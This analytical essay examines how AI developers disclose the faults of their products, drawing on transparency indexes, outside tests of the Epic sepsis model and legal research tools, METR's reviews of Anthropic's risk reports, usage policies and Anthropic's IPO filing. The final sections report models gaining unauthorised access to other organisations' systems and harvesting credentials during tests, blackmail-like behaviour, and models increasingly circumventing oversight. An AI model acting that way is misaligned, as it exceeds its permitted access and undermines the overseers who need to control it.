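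The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers only major companies, so it avoids the problem of hobbyists. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which others can build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they had disclosed on their main model as of May 2025. Of these questions, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its distribution and use. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 89 percent. This edition, published in December 2025, still appears to be the latest as of early December 2026.

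The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A company earns a point for publishing information, regardless of what it reveals about the product, and a third of the points have little to do with risks to deployers. The total is therefore a poor guide to how frank a company is about its product's faults, though some of the individual questions are more useful.

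| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Permitted and prohibited uses | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| A list of the risks it considered | 9 |
| A list of the safeguards it trained into the model | 8 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Results showing how well the safeguards work | 3 |

Nine companies could name the risks of their models, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. This is close to the predicted pattern, in which developers give numbers for strengths and describe weaknesses in general words. Wan and colleagues explain that good results on capability tests help to sell a model, whereas results on risks could invite lawsuits from customers.

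The top row also fits the theory about liability. All 13 companies published terms of use and rules on what customers may do. Wan and colleagues point out that terms of use set out who is liable for what, which helps the developer if a dispute reaches court.

Four companies published risk results, so the lack of an agreed way to measure harm may explain some of the missing results but not all of them. IBM published a score for each of seven kinds of harm, and one of its models did worst on leaking personal information. But IBM ran that test itself, and the Index doesn't check whether published results are accurate.

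### Why the average score fell

The average in the previous edition, from 2024, was 58. Much of the fall since then comes from changes in the Index, so not all of it reflects a decline in openness.

About two-thirds of the 17-point fall comes from the change in which companies were included. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only 5 or 6 points, to 49. The four companies that joined in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22.

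The questions also became harder. Of the 100 questions, only 9 stayed the same, 55 were new, and Wan and colleagues made the other 36 by revising, splitting or merging older ones. In 2024 a company could earn a point by describing its model's abilities as loosely as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

Scores also depended on whether companies cooperated. All nine returning companies wrote their own reports for the Index in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025, so the researchers collected the information themselves. Reports that the researchers prepared scored about half as high as those that companies wrote, partly because companies can include previously unpublished facts in their reports. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's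 *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary. That suggests some companies have become less willing to disclose information, although the more demanding questions may have put them off.

No one can say exactly how much of the remaining 5 or 6 points reflects real secrecy. Large gains and losses also partly cancel out in the average. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

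Cases where a company stopped publishing information are more informative than the scores. In 2024 OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither did so in 2025. Other omissions matter more to deployers. Meta listed the kinds of harmful output it considered for Llama 2, including unqualified medical advice, but published no similar list for Llama 4. OpenAI explained in its GPT-4 system card how it detects and punishes breaches of its usage policy, but wrote much less about this in the card for a later model, o3.

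Secrecy towards competitors is a better explanation for these omissions than cost or ignorance, which are both weak. Some developers openly cite it. Anthropic described information as proprietary on 27 of the 100 questions, and Google argued that figures on computing power could expose trade secrets and help others reverse-engineer its models. This motive is commercial, but it differs from wanting to hide a product's faults from customers. It explains silence about computing power much better than silence about medical advice.

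### Whether business customers get more

If developers gain by earning customers' trust, those that sell to careful buyers should disclose more. The Index offers some support for this. The four companies in it that sell mainly to businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) averaged 68 points. The seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that sell mainly to consumers, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 23. On the questions about risk, the four business sellers earned 60 percent of the available points, and the other nine companies earned 20 percent.

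Wan and colleagues think business customers ask for more disclosure because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. IBM advertises "enterprise-grade trust" and contrasts its models with others "trained on pirated data". For a company like this, disclosure is part of the sales pitch, which broadly fits the economic theory that sellers with good news about their products will share it.

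All four business sellers wrote their own reports, which tends to raise a score. But the other companies that wrote their own, Google, Meta and OpenAI, averaged 36, a little over half the business sellers' average. A more serious problem is that four companies are a very small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored 39, slightly below Google.

The companies that took part may also be unusually open. Ten others, including Microsoft, did not take part. One company that declined told the researchers that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for firms focused on business customers, but the scores suggest almost the opposite.

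In Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, the Index team concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and less on industry-wide incentives. The scores support this, since all 13 companies have a conflict of interest when they describe their own models, yet one earned 95 points and two earned 14. Knowing that a developer has a conflict of interest is therefore not enough to predict what it will publish. But a company's choice also depends partly on its market. IBM's buyers may reward it for openness in a way that the users of an image generator such as Midjourney don't.

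### Safety documents for AI agents

Hospitals and employers usually buy finished products, and many of the newer ones are agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the public documents for 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025, including ChatGPT Agent and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They looked for 45 facts about each agent and found no information for 17 percent of the 1,350 total. Among the safety-related facts, 56 percent (135 of 240) were missing. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 30.

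Nearly all of the agents run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, and those models have their own documents. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer argues that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying model. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and planning, and tests of the model alone may not reveal how these work together. When a developer relies on the model's documents, its customers don't learn how safe the agent is, though the developer isn't necessarily concealing anything.

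The count understates what developers disclose, because Staufer and colleagues deliberately excluded information about the underlying models. They also relied on public information and did not test the agents. However, they gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and a company that had already published a safety evaluation could easily have pointed to it. Only 23 percent responded, and only four companies offered substantive comments.

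Only four of the 30 agents have a safety evaluation of their own, so at least nine of the 13 that are products for businesses lack one. Business customers may get developers to disclose more about models, but most evidently haven't done so for agents. Novelty may partly explain this, since 24 of the 30 agents first appeared or gained major new features in 2024 or 2025. But it had not stopped developers from describing what their agents could do. The first edition of the survey, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), found ample information about capabilities and uses but limited information about safety.

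## Developers' test results beside outside tests

A document can mention a risk and still mislead readers about how serious it is. One check is to compare the developer's own tests of a system (first-party evaluations) with tests by other people (third-party evaluations). Outsiders usually describe their tests in much more detail than developers do, although the largest comparison exaggerates the difference. Where both have tested the same product, the outside results have sometimes suggested that the developer's figure was far too favorable and sometimes supported it, but the two often measured different things.

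### How much detail each side gives

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares 186 reports that developers issued at a model's release with 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. Sixteen volunteers scored each report or source from 0 to 3 for its detail on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, privacy, environmental cost, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

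| Score | Meaning | What a report might contain on bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No evaluation | Nothing, or a general remark that bias matters |
| 1 | Vague mention | "We check our model for bias" |
| 2 | A result with little about the method | The model's score on a named test of bias |
| 3 | A result with enough about the method to understand it | The same score, with the questions, the way of grading them and the limits of the test |

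When two volunteers scored the same item, they gave it the same score 85 percent of the time. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

The developers' average is low mainly because their reports often omitted whole topics. At release, half of the reports had no evaluation of sensitive content, and about two-thirds had none of bias. A similar share had none of unequal performance (the topic that would cover a hospital's question about accents), and 83 percent had none of privacy.

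The average score for reporting on environmental cost fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. The average for bias fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. Only four models came out in the third quarter of 2022, and the mix of companies changed over time, so the record of a single company is better evidence. Meta reported its bias tests well for an early model called OPT and for its first two LLaMA models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. These companies had already shown that they could run such tests. Some of their staff may have lost confidence in the existing tests of bias, but an employee of one developer told Reuel's team that companies leave out environmental figures to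 avoid looking bad.

### How much of the gap comes from the counting

The two averages, 0.77 and 2.64, can't be compared fairly. A developer whose report didn't cover privacy scored 0 for privacy, but a researcher who tested a model and ignored privacy didn't, because the team found most outside studies by searching for evaluations of these topics. The team also kept only peer-reviewed papers from that search, and reviewers expect authors to explain their methods.

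The published counts allow a rough correction. Developers averaged about 1.7 points at release, counting only the topics they reported on. They averaged about 2.1 in later reports, which entered the comparison on much the same terms as outside studies. Against these averages, the outside studies' lead shrinks from almost 2 points to roughly 0.5 to 1.

The gap between outside and developer scores also shrank when Reuel and colleagues grouped the outside studies by company and entered a 0 for every topic that no study had covered. Outsiders then averaged 2.11 for Google's models and 1.66 for Anthropic's, compared with 1.30 and 0.51 for the companies' own release reports. These outside averages are still generous, because one study of any Google model is enough to fill in a topic for the whole company. The team's regression allowed for company, country and year, but it used the original scores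 and so couldn't correct for uncovered topics.

The corrected gap is still large enough to matter, and most of it comes from topics that developers skip. The researchers also have a conflict of interest, which they disclose, because some of them had contributed to models or evaluations in the study. But Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which employ several of them, averaged only 0.43 and 0.61, so the scores show no obvious sign of favouritism.

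Outside studies don't fully make up for what developers don't report. They focus on popular models, so a hospital that uses an obscure one may find nothing. Outsiders also can't measure energy use or working conditions without data from the developer, and the team found no outside reports on working conditions. Developers sometimes publish missing results later. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after the model, by which time many customers had already chosen it.

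Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail developers gave, not whether their tests were sound. A developer could earn a 3 for fully describing a test that was much too easy, or a 1 for a vague but true statement. To judge accuracy, we need two measurements of the same product.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and doctors can easily miss it early. In 2018 the hospital-records company Epic released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

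Epic's information sheet reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. This measure is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.63 from a test on 38,455 hospital stays.

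The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains most of the difference. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores produced after a clinician had stepped in. Under Epic's method, a model could do well by flagging patients whom doctors were already treating, which is useless as a warning. The model's inputs even included antibiotics. In the researchers' test, it raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12 percent of those patients had sepsis.

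Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said that the researchers and Epic had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, and did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong. Epic may have chosen billing codes for convenience, since they are easy to extract from hospital records. But hospitals buy a sepsis model for early warning, and Epic's figure made the model look much better at that than it was. Healthcare Innovation reported that Singh also argued that Epic's models deserve extra scrutiny because the company controls the platform on which hospitals run other developers' models.

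The model's accuracy varied between hospitals, so the 0.63 doesn't apply everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced scores from 0.47 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A developer that tests in one set of hospitals can therefore honestly publish a figure that is wrong for a customer elsewhere.

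### When outsiders confirmed Epic's figure

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and made two changes in response to critics. It advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it, and it was moving to a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

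Epic's own tests of the new version at three sites gave scores of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues then tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and got 0.82 to 0.92, which they called consistent with Epic's result (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Singh, who had been willing to contradict Epic, also worked on this study.

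| Version | Tester | Where | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Epic | Figures from its information sheet | 0.76–0.83 |
| First | Hospital researchers | University of Michigan, 2018–2019 | 0.63 |
| First | Hospital researchers | Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Second | Epic | Three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| Second | Hospital researchers | The same four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.82–0.92 |
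| Second | Hospital researchers | Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 0.85–0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis |

The last row comes from *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran the second version on 198,494 visits without showing clinicians the results. The same predictions scored 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 against three established definitions of sepsis, so changing the definition alone moved the score by up to 0.09.

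The choice of patients mattered even more. About two-thirds of the visits in that study were by people who went home from the emergency department, most of whom plainly didn't have sepsis. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the model scored only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department, among whom it is harder to tell who has sepsis.

A tester must also decide what counts as one prediction, because the model updates its score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues got 0.82 to 0.92 when they judged each hospital visit as a whole, but 0.72 to 0.83 when they judged every update during the stay separately. Depending on these choices, Epic could truthfully report a score in the low 0.70s or 0.94. A hospital comparing two vendors' figures would need to know which choices each vendor made.

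So Epic's results and the outside results do agree, but only on a limited point. A score of this kind also doesn't show how many false alarms staff will face. At a setting that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients flagged by the second version had sepsis, an improvement on 7 to 14 percent for the first version. Staff would still have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every case that developed within the next 12 hours.

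Epic discloses an important limit by advising hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues followed this advice, so they had to exclude 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. A hospital that read only the headline score would have missed this limit.

The outside researchers may have made errors too. They identified sepsis automatically from records, which doesn't always match a doctor's judgment. The alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers then counted as signs of sepsis, which would have made the model look more accurate. The researchers thought this unlikely to have mattered much, because the number of sepsis cases didn't change when the new version was introduced. All four health systems had trained the model on their own data, so the study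 doesn't show how it performs in hospitals that haven't.

The confirmed figure is for the second version, which many customers don't have. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations used it and more than 100 still used the first version, which did worse at all four health systems. Outside evidence was also slow to arrive. The Michigan study came about three years after the first version's release, and the first test of the second version across several health systems came more than three years after its release.

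### Legal research tools

Vendors of AI tools for lawyers made bolder claims than Epic. Several lawyers had embarrassed themselves by citing chatbot-invented cases in court. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which run the main US legal databases, sold tools that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the tool searches a database for relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. A Thomson Reuters executive said in 2024 that the technique cut false answers in the company's Westlaw tool "to nearly zero", and some vendors advertised "hallucination-free" citations.

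Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found no published evidence for such claims, so they tested the tools themselves. They wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered them in advance so that they couldn't later choose questions to suit the result. They put the questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools (Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and GPT-4, a general chatbot model, and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a point.

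Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65 percent of the questions accurately and hallucinating on about 17 percent. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42 percent and hallucinated on about a third. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent of the questions. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43 percent, according to figures reproduced in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Searching a database therefore helps, but less than the vendors claimed.

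Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Magesh and colleagues point out that the marketing often left "hallucination" undefined. A vendor that promises hallucination-free citations could mean only that every case it cites exists. In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied a rule from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a real abortion case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The citation would pass a test for invented cases, but a lawyer who relied on the answer would get the law wrong. Epic's definition of sepsis similarly produced a figure that customers could easily take to mean more than it did.

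Vendors could fairly object to the choice of questions. The researchers designed them to probe for weaknesses, and some contained a false premise, such as that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented from the decision legalising same-sex marriage, when she had joined it. Ask Practical Law AI failed to correct that mistake and added other false information. Lawyers may ask such questions less often than the researchers did, so the error rate in everyday work could be lower. But lawyers sometimes start from a wrong assumption, and they need to know whether the tool will correct it.

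The products have also changed since the test. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution about the study because it appears to cover older versions. Newer models probably make fewer errors. In an earlier test of general chatbot models on legal questions, Llama 2 hallucinated 88 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 69 percent and GPT-4 58 percent. However, the LLRX article also discusses a court matter involving these vendors' tools that seems to date from after August 2025, so the problem may not have gone away.

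A developer can almost always say an outside test is out of date. Magesh and colleagues posted their first results in 2024 and published the final article in April 2025. In that time, a vendor can release several versions of its product and test each one before release. If a vendor believes its current version does much better, it could easily run a similar set of questions and publish the results. Not publishing results may be a bad sign, or the vendor may just be keeping information from rivals, as companies ordinarily do.

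### A reviewer with access to the unpublished evidence

Hospital researchers and law professors see roughly what a customer sees. METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI models, has had more access to one developer, Anthropic. Anthropic publishes reports on whether its own models could cause a catastrophe, and it gave METR unpublished material to check them against. The reports aren't guidance for customers such as hospitals, but METR's access let an outsider compare what a developer published with some of what it held back, which is very rare.

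METR (2026) first reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, reading it without the redactions in the public version. In May 2026 it reviewed a section of another report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this claim. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public versions of both reports, so the reviews may have improved what other readers were told.

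In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. If METR is right, Anthropic's conclusion could fail for a more capable model even if the safeguards stay the same.

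METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is close to the definition of selective disclosure, and it is stronger evidence than a blank in a model card because METR knew what was missing. It doesn't establish the motive. Anthropic may have withheld the examples for security reasons, since details of gaps in monitoring could help someone exploit them.

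Anthropic also published a good deal of information that made it look bad. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the August 2026 report, lists several embarrassing disclosures, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. Anthropic showed the withheld examples to a reviewer who was free to criticise it in public, which it would have been unlikely to do if it only wanted to hide its weaknesses.

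METR also wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Its conclusion agreed with Anthropic's, but this is therefore much weaker confirmation than Epic received for its second sepsis model, because researchers testing that model could count the patients who fell ill.

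## What one company tells customers, users and investors

METR was able to compare what Anthropic published with what it held back. Few outsiders get that access, but anyone can compare what a company writes for different readers. If a company tells investors about a fault and leaves it out of a later help page, it can't claim that it didn't know about the fault. The comparison also tests the theory's prediction that companies tell sceptical readers more than they tell ordinary customers.

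The company has different legal duties to customers, users and investors. Its contract with a customer mostly settles what the customer may do and who pays when something goes wrong. Advertising law forbids misleading claims on a product page but doesn't generally require a list of faults. US securities law is the strictest of the three. A company that sells shares to the public must describe the main risks of buying them, and buyers can sue over what it leaves out.

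### What customers agree to

The most important parts of a customer's contract here are the usage policy and the terms of service, which divide the costs of failure. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Kevin Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. The number and type varied widely between developers. Some restrictions, such as those aimed at competitors, protected the developer more than the public. Developers alone decided what counted as acceptable, and they rarely published how they enforced their rules.

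For high-stakes work such as medicine, the large developers have settled on fairly similar conditions.

| Developer | Document | Rule on high-stakes uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usage policy, September 2025 | When output reaches consumers in fields such as medicine, law, insurance and hiring, a qualified professional must review it first, and the customer must disclose the use of AI |
| OpenAI | Usage policy, October 2025 | No tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional, and no automated high-stakes decisions without human review |
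| Google | Generative AI policy, December 2024 | No automated decisions that harm people's rights in fields such as health and employment, unless a human supervises |
| Microsoft | Documents on Dragon Copilot | A licensed member of the medical staff reviews and signs every output |

All four companies make human review a condition of use. That is sensible, but reviewers also need to know how many errors to expect and where to look for them, and they won't find this in a usage policy. They won't find the reasons for restrictions there either. A hospital that reads a ban on unsupervised diagnosis can't tell whether the developer tested diagnosis and got poor results, or never tested it and fears lawsuits.

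Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms also make customers responsible for judging whether the output is good enough for their purpose. Neither company promises that the output will be accurate. Anthropic's standard business terms cap its liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. OpenAI's terms for individuals cap its liability at 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater. Under a cap like Anthropic's, a clinic that pays $20,000 a year and loses $2 million over a faulty output could recover at most $20,000 from the developer. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, and a cap in a contract doesn't bind an injured patient who never signed it.

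These clauses are standard in the software business, so they are little evidence about any one product. But in 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each made an exception for copyright, promising to defend certain business customers against claims that a model's output infringed it. Customers had worried about those claims, and the companies competed to reassure them. So developers will accept some liability when buyers insist on it. Accuracy is harder to guarantee, because it depends on what the customer asks and how carefully staff check the answers, but a developer could promise a maximum error rate on an agreed test.

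Product announcements are more encouraging about the same uses. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records, and promoted it as a way to understand test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI's terms told users not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice, and the company also wrote in the announcement that the product was not for diagnosis or treatment. The two texts don't contradict each other, and the gap between them is much narrower than the one between the legal-research vendors' advertising and their tools' error rates. But someone who uploads a worrying blood test probably wants something very close to advice.

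### A rule that changed with the market

OpenAI's rule on military work shows how a usage policy can change as the developer looks for new customers. Until January 2024, the policy explicitly banned military and warfare uses. That month, The Intercept reported, OpenAI rewrote the policy and removed that explicit ban, but still prohibited using its services to develop weapons or harm people. The company said it wanted clearer, more general principles, and that some national-security work, such as cybersecurity, fitted its mission. In June 2025, the US Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

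The order of events fits a commercial motive, although the old rule was broad enough to stop harmless work. OpenAI's stated reasons concerned the clarity of the rules and the kinds of work it wanted to allow. They had little to do with how well its models performed, so a use that was once forbidden to deployers may be no safer now that it is permitted.

### The limit that Anthropic kept

Anthropic also loosened its terms for national-security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, directed his department (formerly the Department of Defense) to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept such a clause within three days. Anthropic refused on February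 26. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through the appeals court's opinion.

One reason Amodei gave for refusing was that current AI systems weren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. The case is relevant to usage guidance because a developer told one of the world's largest customers that its product was unfit for a use the customer didn't want to rule out.

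President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, presented "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic later warned investors of "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the litigation ended. Customers might delay purchases, cancel them or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

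A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it for protected speech. But in September the appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the supply-chain designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

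Whoever wins, the dispute is good evidence that a developer doesn't always write its policy to suit a particular customer. It is weaker evidence of candour in general. Anthropic sells itself partly on its reputation for safety, and The State of AI, a news site, argues that its willingness to talk about danger has been commercially useful. If it had given way, it might have lost staff and other customers. Anthropic could also afford the loss. Its revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A small developer that depended on one government contract might have had to sign.

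Anthropic openly announced the two limits, which concern what customers may do with Claude. This is little evidence of whether it is equally open about the everyday faults that a hospital would care about.

### Why a prospectus is so long

Anthropic gave investors a much fuller list of faults when it prepared to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on October 26. The main part of such a filing is the prospectus, which a company must give to potential buyers of its shares and which must include a section on risk factors. The SEC doesn't vouch for the contents, and Anthropic had to state on the cover that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

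The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing ran to about 69,800 words, roughly 30 percent of the whole document. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares this with 50,400 words in the filing from Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, and 15,600 in Meta's. A hospital would be unlikely to get even a hundredth as much information about risks from the supplier of its note-taking software.

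However, the length of a company's risk disclosures is a poor measure of its candour, because the law encourages long ones. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one it needed to include. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and the company itself has very few defences. A later law protects companies from liability for many forecasts published with suitable warnings, but it excludes initial public offerings. The lawyers who draft a prospectus therefore have much more reason to add a risk than to remove one.

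Adding risks to the filing also does the company little harm. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Investors expect such lists, and they still bought 980 million Anthropic shares at $83 each in what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* calls a record offering. The price rose on the first day of trading. The same warnings on a help page might put off more customers, since rival products' help pages don't carry them.

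The law encourages precision about past events. A company can mislead investors by calling an event a mere possibility when it knows the event has occurred. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed a claim of this kind to proceed against Alphabet, Google's parent company. So the most informative passages in a prospectus tend to be about past events.

Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed in its filing that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to get administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic also acknowledged that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail, and that they were getting better at circumventing oversight.

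The company also had to keep the filing up to date until the sale. It published an amendment on November 2, a week after the first version. Rijo reports that the amendment added a warning that Anthropic might "imminently" reach a threshold in its own safety policy for AI dramatically speeding up progress. The company was on its third amendment by November 17, whereas nobody requires a company to revise its help pages that often.

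### Six warnings and the pages customers see

Brittney Ball, who writes a newsletter on technical documentation, checked whether Anthropic also told its customers what it told investors. In *This Week In AI Docs*, Ball (2026) picked six disclosures from the risk factors in the third amendment and looked for the same facts in Anthropic's help centre, its privacy pages for business customers and its research posts. She scored each disclosure out of two points.

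| Points | Where the fact appeared | Disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | On a page for users, as specifically as in the filing | 1 |
| 1 | In a weaker version for users, or only on a public research page | 4 |
| 0 | Only in the filing | 1 |

Anthropic scored 6 out of 12. The only fact that carried over in full was that Claude sometimes makes things up, which most AI companies admit. Ball found that the facts furthest from users were about Anthropic's own history.

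Ball calls this pattern the "Audience Inversion", in which companies describe a risk more specifically the further their readers are from the people who bear it. That would be a serious failing in usage guidance, but six items chosen by one person are weak evidence for it. Ball selected disclosures that would change a decision by a user, a parent or a business customer, and excluded those that mattered mainly to shareholders, such as the supply of computing power. Someone else applying the same rule might have picked a different six, and a single item can change the result by up to a sixth of the total.

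Ball gave only one point for a fact on a research page, even if Anthropic gave more detail there than in the filing, because an ordinary user is unlikely to find it. By Ball's account, this lowered the score on two items. With full marks for both, Anthropic would have had 8 out of 12. Ball's reasoning is fair for parents and office workers, but a hospital's AI committee can be expected to read research posts. Ball also worked only from the filing to the other pages, and so would have missed anything Anthropic tells customers but not investors. Ball didn't search Anthropic's system cards either, where a technical customer might look first.

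Ball disclosed using Claude to edit the newsletter and reported owning no Anthropic stock. The same issue gave Anthropic an overall grade of C minus. That grade isn't independent support for the score, because the documentation ethics protocol behind it is also Ball's own.

### Checking three of the items

Anthropic's help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* is reasonably frank about invented answers. It explains that Claude can produce quotations that look authoritative but have no basis in fact, and it tells users not to treat Claude as their only source. It says these errors happen "occasionally". *Can I trust the models’ output?*, from the French developer Mistral AI, uses the same word and also advises users to check. A hospital could not work out an error rate from that word. Ball's full marks are right on the scale Ball set, but the fact communicated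 best is also one that a company can admit without looking worse than its competitors.

The four break-ins are harder to judge. Anthropic had written about them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* on September 9, nearly seven weeks before it filed the prospectus, so it can't fairly be accused of saving the news for investors. In that paper, it judged the models' behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. According to Mills, Anthropic said in the filing that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Both statements can be true, but researchers got a plainer and harsher verdict than an investor would take from that sentence in the filing.

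The part of Ball's complaint that still stands is that customers had to find the post themselves. The two help pages Ball examined dated from March and May, before the post existed, so they may not mention it simply because nobody updated them. Most people who look up help with a wrong answer wouldn't need to read about a cybersecurity test, but a company that lets Claude work unsupervised inside its computer systems would. A warning in the instructions for setting up such a system would serve that company better than a post in the research section of the website.

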